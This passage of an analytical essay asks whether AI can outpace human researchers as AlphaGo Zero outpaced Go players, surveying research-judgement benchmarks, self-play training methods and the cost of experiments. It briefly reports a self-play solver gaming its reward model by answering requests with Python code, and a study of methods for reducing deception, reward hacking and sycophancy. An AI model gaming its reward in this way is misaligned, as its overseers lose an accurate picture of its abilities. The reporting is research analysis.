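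Baig and colleagues also found biases that voting can't remove. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Showing each pair in both orders cancels most of this. Another bias is harder to cancel. The researchers told both people and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Asking it again would mostly produce the same wrong answers. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs, so someone who knows about a bias can sometimes remove it.

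The human figure of 77% also comes only from researchers who had discussed each proposal with a colleague, and only from pairs with a confident verdict and a wide gap. Before any discussion, and counting verdicts at every level of confidence, two researchers who scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it, far less time than anyone would take to choose a four-month project. The 77% therefore describes quick verdicts on easy pairs, and the models' 60% comes from the same pairs. People and models would presumably both do worse on two proposals picked at random, so 0.11 standard deviations is an optimistic estimate of what Fable 5 could gain per round.

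In 17% of the cases where researchers disagreed, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23% they made different predictions that an experiment could test, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which an experiment can't resolve.

The labels record preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model with better judgement than the ten researchers would sometimes disagree with them and lose points. TASTE could therefore show AI catching up with experienced researchers but not passing them. Any test that uses human opinion as the right answer has the same limit, which makes the top of the human range much harder to locate in research judgement than in Go.

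### Telling sound plans from flawed ones

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used many more examples to study a narrower question, whether the planned experiments could properly test the idea. It selected 1,099 of the 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all with reviewers who broadly agreed about how sound the work was. Reviewers had rated 641 of the selected papers as sound and 458 as weak. A language model then cut each paper back to a proposal by removing the results.

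Twelve models, all from before the summer of 2026, approved on average 74% of the weak proposals and 92% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, approvals fell to 20% of the weak proposals and 36% of the sound ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was among the best judges under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

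These figures can be turned into a value of q. Give the judge one sound proposal and one weak one, let it choose the one it approves, and toss a coin if it approves both or neither. If it approves a share h of sound proposals and a share f of weak ones, it picks the sound one with probability

q = ½ + (h − f) / 2

The value of q is 0.59 with the ordinary instructions and 0.58 with the strict ones. The strict instructions made the models reject plans more often but did not, on average, make them better at telling good plans from bad. Some models did better than the average. By the same formula, GPT-5.4 reached 0.70 with the ordinary instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.69 with the strict ones, so the best judges in the group would allow a much faster gain than the typical one.

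The reviewers had seen the finished papers, including the results, so they may have noticed weaknesses that weren't visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. The tendency to approve is therefore probably real, although only one researcher judged each proposal. Ho and colleagues also left out papers with middling scores, so the models' q would be lower in ordinary use, where many proposals are middling.

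Other tests use citations as the measure of good research. In TastyBench, a 2025 test that Baig and colleagues mention, models read short descriptions of 38 papers on training language models and ranked them by how fast they had gathered citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this. When Gemini could read the papers' introductions and methods, its ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true one (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Those sections often discuss the results, however, so the model had seen part of the answer. The sample is also tiny, and citations depend on fame and fashion as well as merit. TastyBench shows little more than that the models of late 2025 were not obviously good at spotting influential work.

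### Mathematicians without proof checkers

Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, accepts Pope's loop but thinks it leaves out the most important part of how people make progress. He imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new information. AI can now do something similar with a proof checker, but mathematicians built their subject before proof checkers existed.

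They could do so, Byrnes argues, because people can sense whether ideas are plausible and coherent, an ability he calls discernment. It works in any field, including those where nothing can check the answer, such as law, economics or military strategy. It also improves with use. Someone who thinks about mathematics for years gets better at judging which mathematical ideas are likely to be right and important, even if no one marks their answers. If people's judgment can improve along with their ideas, then open-ended progress doesn't require a perfect score, and a future AI could have the same ability.

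One of Byrnes's examples is Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of much of twentieth-century mathematics. Grothendieck felt slow and clumsy next to colleagues who picked up new ideas easily. According to the account Byrnes relies on, Grothendieck's advantage was an exceptional sense of whether he had found the right way to think about something.

Byrnes then distinguishes between judging an idea by new evidence from outside, such as an experiment, and judging it by internal plausibility, which includes elegance, consistency, and fit with what people already know. Natural selection uses only evidence, since it keeps the variations that survive without understanding any of them. Mathematics without proof checkers uses only plausibility. Most research combines the two, and Byrnes calls evidence the fuel and plausibility "the engine and steering wheel". A researcher needs a sense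 of what is plausible to decide which experiment is worth running and what its result means. He points out that in every science some people have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that much useful evidence is already in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

Byrnes also imagines a sceptic replying that the fields in which people must judge without evidence, from moral philosophy to the safety of advanced AI, are the ones that have made hardly any progress in fifty years. Where people do make progress, the sceptic argues, reality corrects them. Armies give up outdated strategies after losing battles, and badly run companies go bankrupt. Byrnes thinks this argument has some truth but is much too strong. He adds that it doesn't affect his main point, because an AI that can generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them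 could go far beyond human knowledge whichever kind of judgement it used.

The sceptic's reply matters more for the question of speed than Byrnes allows. His best example is mathematics, the field where people have the most to go on without an experiment. Anyone can check a proof step by step, and a contradiction shows that something has gone wrong, so mathematicians' mistakes don't pile up in one direction, in the terms of the earlier calculation. But a school of philosophers or economists can share a mistaken assumption for a generation while its members find each other's work highly plausible. An AI with human-quality discernment that thinks a thousand times faster might reach the same dead end a thousand times sooner.

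Still, Byrnes has shown that a perfect verifier isn't necessary, which refutes the simplest version of the objection to the Go comparison. Pope's loop doesn't rule out a judge that improves. It is still unclear whether AI's own judgement can correct itself as mathematicians' judgement does. In early 2025, Byrnes thought public models couldn't yet do this to any significant degree. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense drops it for good, and textbooks leave out ideas that turned out wrong. A model could notice the same mistake during a conversation, but the correction was lost when the conversation ended.

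### Judging an experiment before and after it

TASTE and SoundnessBench test only how well a model judges plausibility, since it never sees a result. AI does much better when it can also judge by evidence. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. The same second model writes and runs the code in every test, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one chip.

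Twenty-four human experts worked on the problems under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They compared how much computing time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. So AI has probably passed good specialists at deciding which experiment to run next, once someone has chosen the problem and supplied a score.

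Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four of the problems. They told the models that somebody would grade their work, but not how. On these problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Four problems are too few to make either drop statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, who could see the score and would surely have slowed down without it too. Most likely, hiding the score roughly halves AI's efficiency at this kind of work, a much smaller loss than the TASTE results might suggest.

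Without access to the real score, the models in nearly every attempt put together a set of test questions and measured their progress on it. Opus 5.0 often built its set from public data that resembled what it expected the graders to use. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. The newer model was thus better at making a substitute for the missing score. These problems did have a definite score, so a sensible guess at it could be right. There may be no such score for a question such as which safety risk deserves attention first.

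In another part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn used 1,173 experiments to test how well models could predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier ones. This is close to the definition of research judgement, and the predictions can be checked against actual scores instead of human opinion. The simple baseline was to guess that each experiment would score the same as the one before it, while random variation between repeated runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models got about halfway from the baseline to that limit, and models have improved steadily since 2023. So AI can partly predict experimental results, even though it is poor at predicting which proposals researchers will like.

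The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This mistake is surprising in a system with such strong results, because introductions to statistics warn against it. Better training could probably correct it.

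### Choosing the question

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of a problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn say is an important part of research judgement. Two studies from November 2026 test it in different ways. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and asked them what research to do next. It collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas and compared them with what scientists in those areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the scientists' work in broad direction, but much less closely in concrete approach.

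*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. It reports that the newest models designed better studies than that scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong and colleagues find models weaker on the details than on the direction, and Hall and Myers find nearly the opposite, but the two studies measure different things. IdeaTaste scores a proposal by how closely it resembles what people went on to do, so a better method that nobody thought of would count against the model. Hall and Myers test whether the AI's work is better than one eminent scholar's. Most political science professors would also fail to choose better questions than that scholar. Neither study shows that AI chooses questions worse than an ordinary researcher does, which is the comparison needed to place it within the human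 range.

### Training judgement directly

So far, AI's research judgement may have improved mainly as a by-product of general progress. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the leading laboratories may not yet be training for it, and that once they do, it could improve faster than Jaffe and Sherburn's own figures suggest. Pope's loop also needs a way to score research judgement, and the candidates are human preferences, citations and the outcomes of experiments.

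Human preferences take a lot of expert time to collect. Baig and colleagues allotted their ten researchers about 90 hours in total for reading and discussion, which produced 92 pairs good enough for the final test. Each comparison therefore took roughly an hour of expert time, and other experts would still dispute about a quarter of the results. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, got a definite result from each of 4.9 million games in three days. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to check whether training has worked, rather than as training data. They also tried showing models some of the researchers' earlier preferences before asking them to judge. This helped some models and not others, and the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model trained on many more such examples might learn the same shortcuts more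 thoroughly.

Citations are free and exist for millions of papers. Baig and colleagues list *AI can learn scientific taste*, a 2026 paper by Jingqi Tong and others, among the studies that use citations to measure judgement. A model trained to predict citations could well learn something about quality, because influential papers are often good. It would also learn which topics are fashionable and which phrases attract attention. As its proposals grew more like highly cited papers, expected citations would become a worse measure of their quality, and the gain would end as Pope describes. Citations also take a year or more to arrive, so they are slow to correct a model that has gone wrong.

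Outcomes are the best guide, because an experiment can fail even if everyone liked the idea. Inherent, a company founded by former DeepMind employees, seems to have taken this approach. SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), which offers machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch report, describes an agent called Faraday that the company trained by reinforcement learning to decide which experiments are worth running. Faraday uses a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, and reportedly did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at reproducing published research on its own. If so, a laboratory can train some research judgement directly, without waiting for larger models. But unlike someone reproducing a paper, a researcher starting on a new question doesn't know whether it is worth asking or roughly what the answer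 should be.

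## Data that AI generates for itself outside games

An AI system needs problems to practise on and a way to check its answers if it is to get better at research through practice. AlphaGo Zero had both. It played against a copy of itself, which kept the games about as hard as it could handle, and the rules of Go gave every game a correct result. A language model that invents a mathematics problem has neither advantage. It may not have the correct answer, the problem may have no answer, and the model can easily generate thousands of problems that are trivial or impossible.

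Since 2025 several groups have looked for substitutes, and their methods share a basic design. A language model writes a problem in the role of proposer, then tries to solve it in the role of solver, usually several times. Some kind of check determines which answers count as correct. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems the solver gets right only some of the time.

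### Problems that a computer can answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses short computer programs as problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the solver might have to predict the output 7 from the input 3, or find the input 4 that produces the output 9. When the program is missing, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

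The proposer writes the program and the input, but the output comes from running the program in Python. So the model can set a problem without knowing the answer and still get a correct answer to train on, much as the rules of Go determined who had won each game. The system also discards programs that crash or that give different outputs when it runs them twice.

To keep the problems suitably difficult, the system bases the proposer's reward on the solver's success rate, s, over several tries at each problem. The reward is 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. With eight tries, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for problems that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, the reward for familiar problems falls, so the proposer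 has to find harder ones.

The best-known run started from a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Alibaba had built for programming. Its average score on tests of code and mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. It gained 15.2 points on mathematics, although it had trained only on code. Such improvement on tasks a system didn't train on, known as transfer, was much smaller in models trained on human-chosen coding problems, which gained an average of 0.65 points on mathematics. Larger models also gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for 14 billion. On problems like those in its training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving.

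In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, starting from a general model that scored 39.8%. It reached 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when the proposer was trained too. Learning to set better problems, the counterpart of AlphaGo Zero's ever-stronger opponent, therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the gain.

### Dropping the outside check

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without Python. Its solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. It keeps a question for training only if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. Three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model by about 6.5 points.

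In the fourth round its score fell from 49.1% to 46.5%. As the questions got harder, the majority answer was wrong more often. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 79% of the majority answers as right in the first round and 63% in the third. In a second check, Google's Gemini found a fall from 71% to 49%. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers are the main cause of the decline, because their smallest model started getting worse when 71% of its training answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training a model only on its own output makes it less varied and exaggerates its habits. Larger models took longer to decline, but every size they tested eventually did.

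*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to everyday requests, which often have no single right answer to vote on. A reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the solver's replies. After training, the model beat its original version in 40.6% of comparisons, compared with 40.9% for a model trained on an existing collection of requests. An unchanged copy would win a third of the time and tie or lose the rest. In some runs, the solver began answering most requests with Python code because the reward model scored code highly. Adding a second score for general quality fixed this. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely without breaking down, which does not show that the model kept improving.

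All the gains on mathematics and code so far came from base models, which have learned from human text but have had no further training by trial and reward. The leading laboratories have already given their models a lot of this training. *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) tested Absolute Zero and R-Zero on models that had already been trained beyond the base stage. The two methods added between 0.6 and 1.6 points in mathematics on two models trained to follow instructions. On two models trained to reason, three of the four results were worse than without self-play.

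Kwan and colleagues think the proposer keeps writing variations on familiar problems. Their method, OpenSIR, also relies on majority votes but rewards the proposer for problems that differ in content from earlier ones. Starting from the single question "What is 1+1?", it raised the scores of the instruction-following models by 3.6 points on average and those of the reasoning models by 3.1. The instruction-following models gained more this way than from training on over 7,000 problems with human answers. So variety can partly make up for the missing check on answers, but a gain of three points is far smaller than the gains from self-play in Go.

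### Bringing in something from outside

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, argue that self-play always levels off or collapses without outside information. Mistakes in invented questions and answers build up, and because the proposer and solver have the same information, neither can really challenge the other. In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question that the passage answers. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. Four base models gained 5.7 to 11.9 points on tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

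Liu and colleagues also tested whether the two roles improved each other. When they froze an early solver and gave it questions from later proposers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they froze an early proposer instead, later solvers raised the success rate on its questions from 55% to 85%. Go programs get the same mutual improvement from playing copies of themselves. But SPICE's answers come from existing documents, so it is a better way of learning what people have written down and can't supply a fact that nobody has discovered. *Dr. Zero* (2026) presents a method for training models to use a search engine, which has the same limit, and reports that the method matches or beats strong models trained on prepared questions and answers.

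A more ambitious method has the model write entire practice environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a program that keeps track of a situation, responds to each action and awards a score, such as a game of guessing a five-letter word in six tries. The model thus builds its own simulator and verifier. It also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward for designing the environment is how much the hint raises the solver's score. The model earns nothing for impossible tasks, which the solver fails even with the hint, or for trivial ones, which the solver can do without it.

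With a model of 30 billion parameters, SPADE scored on average 5.3 points higher than the best method that used a fixed set of environments, across eight tests in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. This could be commercially important, since laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on environments. But the model still needed outside documents to keep its designs varied and useful. Each environment is also a program that contains only what the model puts into it. A solver can learn to plan ahead or check its work there, but it can't find out whether a new training method works on large models if nobody knows that yet.

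| Method | Where the right answer comes from | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | running a program | +10.2 points in code and mathematics (7 billion parameters) |
| R-Zero | majority of the solver's own answers | about +6.5 points in mathematics (4 billion), then a decline |
| Language Self-Play | a reward model | wins 40.6% against its original version, where an unchanged copy would win 33% |
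| OpenSIR | majority of the solver's own answers | +3.1 to +3.6 points in mathematics on finished models |
| SPICE | a document the solver can't see | +5.7 to +11.9 points in mathematics and general reasoning |
| SPADE | a scoring rule in a program the model writes | +5.3 points over the best fixed set of environments (30 billion) |

These results can't be ranked against each other because the starting models and tests differ. The baselines differ too: SPADE's figure is a lead over a rival method, while most of the others are gains over an untrained starting point.

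### Whether self-play teaches a model anything new

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried to distinguish these causes using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before self-play, a model solves the first in 5% of its attempts and the second in 2%, so its average score on a single attempt is 3.5%. With 64 attempts, its chance of solving the first problem at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, and its chance of solving the second is 73%, for an average of 84%. After self-play, it solves the first problem in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises to 30%, but its score with 64 attempts falls to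 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with their base models. The trained models did better when k was small, and the base models did better when k was large. The base models' advantage wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that self-play destroyed any abilities. The researchers also found no sign of new abilities. The trained models' answers grew less varied during training, even though the proposer was setting harder problems.

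Chae and colleagues argue formally that self-play can't take a model beyond its base model. Training by reward makes a model's successful attempts more likely. If the model has no chance of producing some solution, that solution never earns a reward, and its probability stays at zero.

The formal argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to AlphaGo Zero. Before training, its network gave every legal move some probability, so with an unimaginably large k, the untrained program would have passed any test of Go by chance. A language model likewise gives almost every possible text a tiny probability. Progress depends on whether practice on problems the model can sometimes solve makes solutions to harder ones common enough to turn up and earn a reward. This happened round after round in Go but apparently not in the models that Chae and colleagues tested, though they studied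 only one method and two fairly small models.

Kwan and colleagues' results on finished models fit the idea of a bound. If self-play mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, it should add little to models that have already had such training, and Absolute Zero and R-Zero added little. The gains from SPICE and SPADE don't contradict this, since average scores also rise when a model becomes more reliable. The hundreds of open mathematics problems that OpenAI's model solved in 2026 are harder to reconcile with a low bound, because nobody had published solutions it could have learned from. But outsiders don't know how often the base model behind it would have found the same proofs, given enough attempts.

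### Reasoning models as a source of training data

Greater reliability may matter more than it sounds. In January 2025, the writer Gwern argued that "much of the point" of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to produce training data for its successor, o3 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Gwern explained that if o1 tried several approaches before reaching the right answer, OpenAI could cut out the dead ends and train o3 on the clean version, so that o3 would find the answer more directly.

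AlphaGo Zero similarly trained each network to propose immediately the moves that the previous one had found by searching. Gwern's *AI Cannibalism* describes a simple version in which a model makes n attempts and then trains on the best one. The goal is to make the model as smart as n copies of itself working together. In the example of the two problems, the base model needs about 20 attempts on average to solve the first, but a successor trained on the solution might need only one or two. The successor can then spend its remaining attempts on problems that used to take hundreds, and its successes there become training data for the next model.

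Chae and colleagues see this process as a limit, while Gwern sees it as one step in a series. Both could be right about that step, but they disagree about whether the next model can take another. Experiments on a single small model over a few hundred training steps are weak evidence about what happens when a laboratory repeats the process with each new generation. Gwern's procedure does depend on knowing which attempts ended well. Laboratories can check this for a calculation or a program that has to pass tests, but when a long chain of thought ends in a research proposal, they have no answer to compare it with.

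### Why the work stays close to mathematics and code

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed this research and found that it was concentrated in fields where answers can be checked, with few studies of creative writing, scientific hypotheses or other open-ended work. They take this as a sign that self-play advances mainly where checking is possible. The gains in the table are therefore almost no evidence about the parts of research that lack a score.

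In one of the survey's own experiments, language models invented 1,000 requests each, and Yu and colleagues estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without any examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11, while two other leading models produced fewer. A reference set of only 175 requests contained the equivalent of 20 kinds. When a model could draw on that whole set, the number rose to 29. Models thus produce surprisingly little variety without examples, but they can go beyond a good set of examples once they have one. This is a handicap for a system meant to choose its own research problems, though reading the scientific literature could perhaps reduce it.

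Another experiment tested AI judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Nine models averaged 47% accuracy, which rose to 75% when they were given a list of explicit criteria. Such criteria could replace part of the missing check if someone can write down in advance what makes an answer good. For a new kind of research, writing them may be as hard as judging the result.

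The survey also found that repeatedly training a model on its own answers soon stops helping, even in mathematics. A model with 7 billion parameters rose from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, but further rounds helped little or made it worse. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model also peaked after three rounds. AlphaGo Zero went through 196 rounds in its three-day run and was still improving weeks into its longer run.

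Researchers have begun work on fields where answers can't be checked. *J-Zero* (2026), which covers both these fields and ones with checkable answers, trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver so that the judge can improve as the answers do. The judge learns from a fixed set of preferences, so its training is partly tied to data from outside the loop. The paper still describes self-improvement without a check as "substantially less explored".

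### Learning from the world instead of from people

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect AI to overcome these limits. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has nearly used up the human writing that can still improve a strong model, and that human writing can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They expect future systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting and observing what happens. Such data gets better as the system does, just as AlphaGo Zero's games did.

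Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. That is about 1,000 times the number of proofs it started with, and about 20 times the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

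AlphaProof complicates the argument that AI will pass human researchers quickly because it starts with human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas a language model already knows most of what people have written about a subject, so it may need far fewer trials to become useful. The smaller experiments support this. R-Zero, for example, built its training sets from about 240,000 answers over three rounds, a twentieth of the number of games AlphaGo Zero played, though this raised the model's test score by only a few points. Human knowledge lets a model skip the stage of random attempts, but that doesn't mean the model needs little practice to go well beyond that knowledge.

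The head start can also include human mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. They think that reasoning harder within either framework would not have been enough to escape it, and that people had to make predictions, run experiments and notice when the results didn't fit. R-Zero has the same problem on a small scale, because a mistake that most of the solver's answers share becomes the answer it trains on. AlphaGo Zero had no human errors to unlearn, although self-play gave Go programs blind spots of their own.

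Silver and Sutton would therefore replace human opinions of an idea with measurements of its effects. If a person scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the system can't learn to prefer ideas that the person undervalues. They list many measurements that could serve as rewards, including exam results, energy use, profits and the strength of a material. To keep a system from optimizing one measurement at the expense of everything else, they suggest a second network that combines measurements according to what the user wants and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

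This is a serious answer to the complaint that research has no score, but so far it is mostly a forecast. The successes that Silver and Sutton cite come from games, simulators and mathematics. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect new systems to do so by combining the breadth of language models with the ability to act on computers and in laboratories. Investors seem to find this plausible. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post on their ideas, Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported first investment of about $1 billion.

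Measurements from the world also differ greatly in how useful they are to a learner and how soon they are available. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system working on global warming could use measured carbon dioxide as its reward, but the level changes over years and for many reasons unrelated to the system's actions. The strength of a new material is a much better signal, and they propose getting it from a simulator, which is quick but only as accurate as the physics programmed into it. In AI research, the natural measurement is how well a newly trained model performs, which requires training the model first.

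## What an experiment costs compared with a game of Go

In AI research, experiments take the place of the simulator. A researcher usually has to train a model with a new method to find out whether the method works. Training happens on a computer, as a game of Go does, so a laboratory can automate its experiments and run many at once. But an experiment takes much more computing than a game of Go, and the result may hold only for models of the size tested.

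### Trials and what they cost

The agents run by Chen and colleagues tried 163 training methods in the August 2026 search for ways to make a small language model less deceptive. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 30,000 times as many trials. The agents trained the model with each method for about half an hour on one chip. In AlphaZero's 34-hour run, 5,000 chips generated 21 million games, so each game took an average of 29 seconds of chip time. An experiment therefore took about 60 times as much chip time as a game, on a far more powerful chip.

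The agents still overtook the best human proposal on deception after 9.7 hours. The whole search used about 80 chip-hours of training, compared with 170,000 for AlphaZero's games. The humans couldn't test their proposals, but the agents needed at most a few hundred trials to pass an experienced group. The huge difference in the number of trials between Go and research therefore doesn't settle how long AI will take to pass human researchers. More trials didn't mean better results, either. The agents closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking with 44 methods, but only 26% on sycophancy with 221.

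The agents could manage with so few trials partly because they started from a survey of earlier work, which four other agents wrote before each search. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey in a search on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. In another comparison, they stopped the agents from reading each other's results, and the share fell from 23% to 17%. They ran each version only once, so these differences may be partly luck. Each trial also gave the agents more to learn from than a single win or loss, because they saw a separate score for each test and could think about why a method had helped on one and not on another.

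Trials become scarcer as models grow. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it tested a little over 50 solutions in 60 hours. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. No laboratory can train such a model 163 times to see what works. Experiments already use most of the computing in AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

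### Testing on small models

Researchers usually save computing by testing ideas on small models and using only the successful ones on large models. This works fairly well if the sizes are close. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of training text. In about 80% of comparisons, the collection that was better for a model with 150 million parameters was also better for one with a billion. By the earlier formula for judges who make mistakes, someone who chooses correctly that often makes at least 60% as much progress as a perfect judge, using a small fraction of the computing.

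For other choices, the better option changes with a smaller difference in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times a model should go through the same text when text is scarce. At 35 million parameters, 36 passes gave a lower error than 24, but at 80 million, 24 were clearly better. A laboratory that relied on the smaller test would have repeated its text too often. Some wrong choices would have mattered little, though, since 16 passes were almost as good as 24 at the larger size.

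A more expensive mistake of this kind concerned scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used them to work out how to divide a growing computing budget between larger models and more training text, and recommended putting most of it into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in Kaplan's experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a recent survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models.

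Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found signs of a wider problem. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without many of the improvements from those years and found that, together, these made training less than ten times as efficient. Including published estimates for other improvements still gave a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

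Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in large models. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network for text. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the computing the LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, but only 1/29 to reach a better one. When they extended this trend to 2023 computing budgets, the advantage grew to about 350-fold. Correcting Kaplan's recommendation added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes give a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of the 3,360-fold total they can account for. Because efficiency gains multiply, they compare logarithms, and on that scale the two changes make up 88% of the total.

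This result is itself a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the exact figures depend heavily on how fast LSTMs improve with size. Small tests did show that the Transformer was much better, and only understated by how much. Gundlach and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that an idea could look worse than its rivals in a small test but beat them in a large model. A laboratory that relies on small tests would discard such an idea without discovering the mistake.

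Small tests can also make an idea look too good. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small training runs. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. The Transformer's value grows with model size, so if they are right, a laboratory can't correct its small tests by adjusting every result by the same amount.

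Small experiments have nonetheless produced much of what laboratories use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The computing needed for the more demanding improvements has doubled every year. But this count doesn't show how much each improvement helped, and in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction a single design contributed more than everything else combined.

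### Choosing experiments better

A researcher can also save compute by running fewer bad experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn measure research judgement by this saving. On their problems, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the models now reach a good result earlier. The quality of their final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

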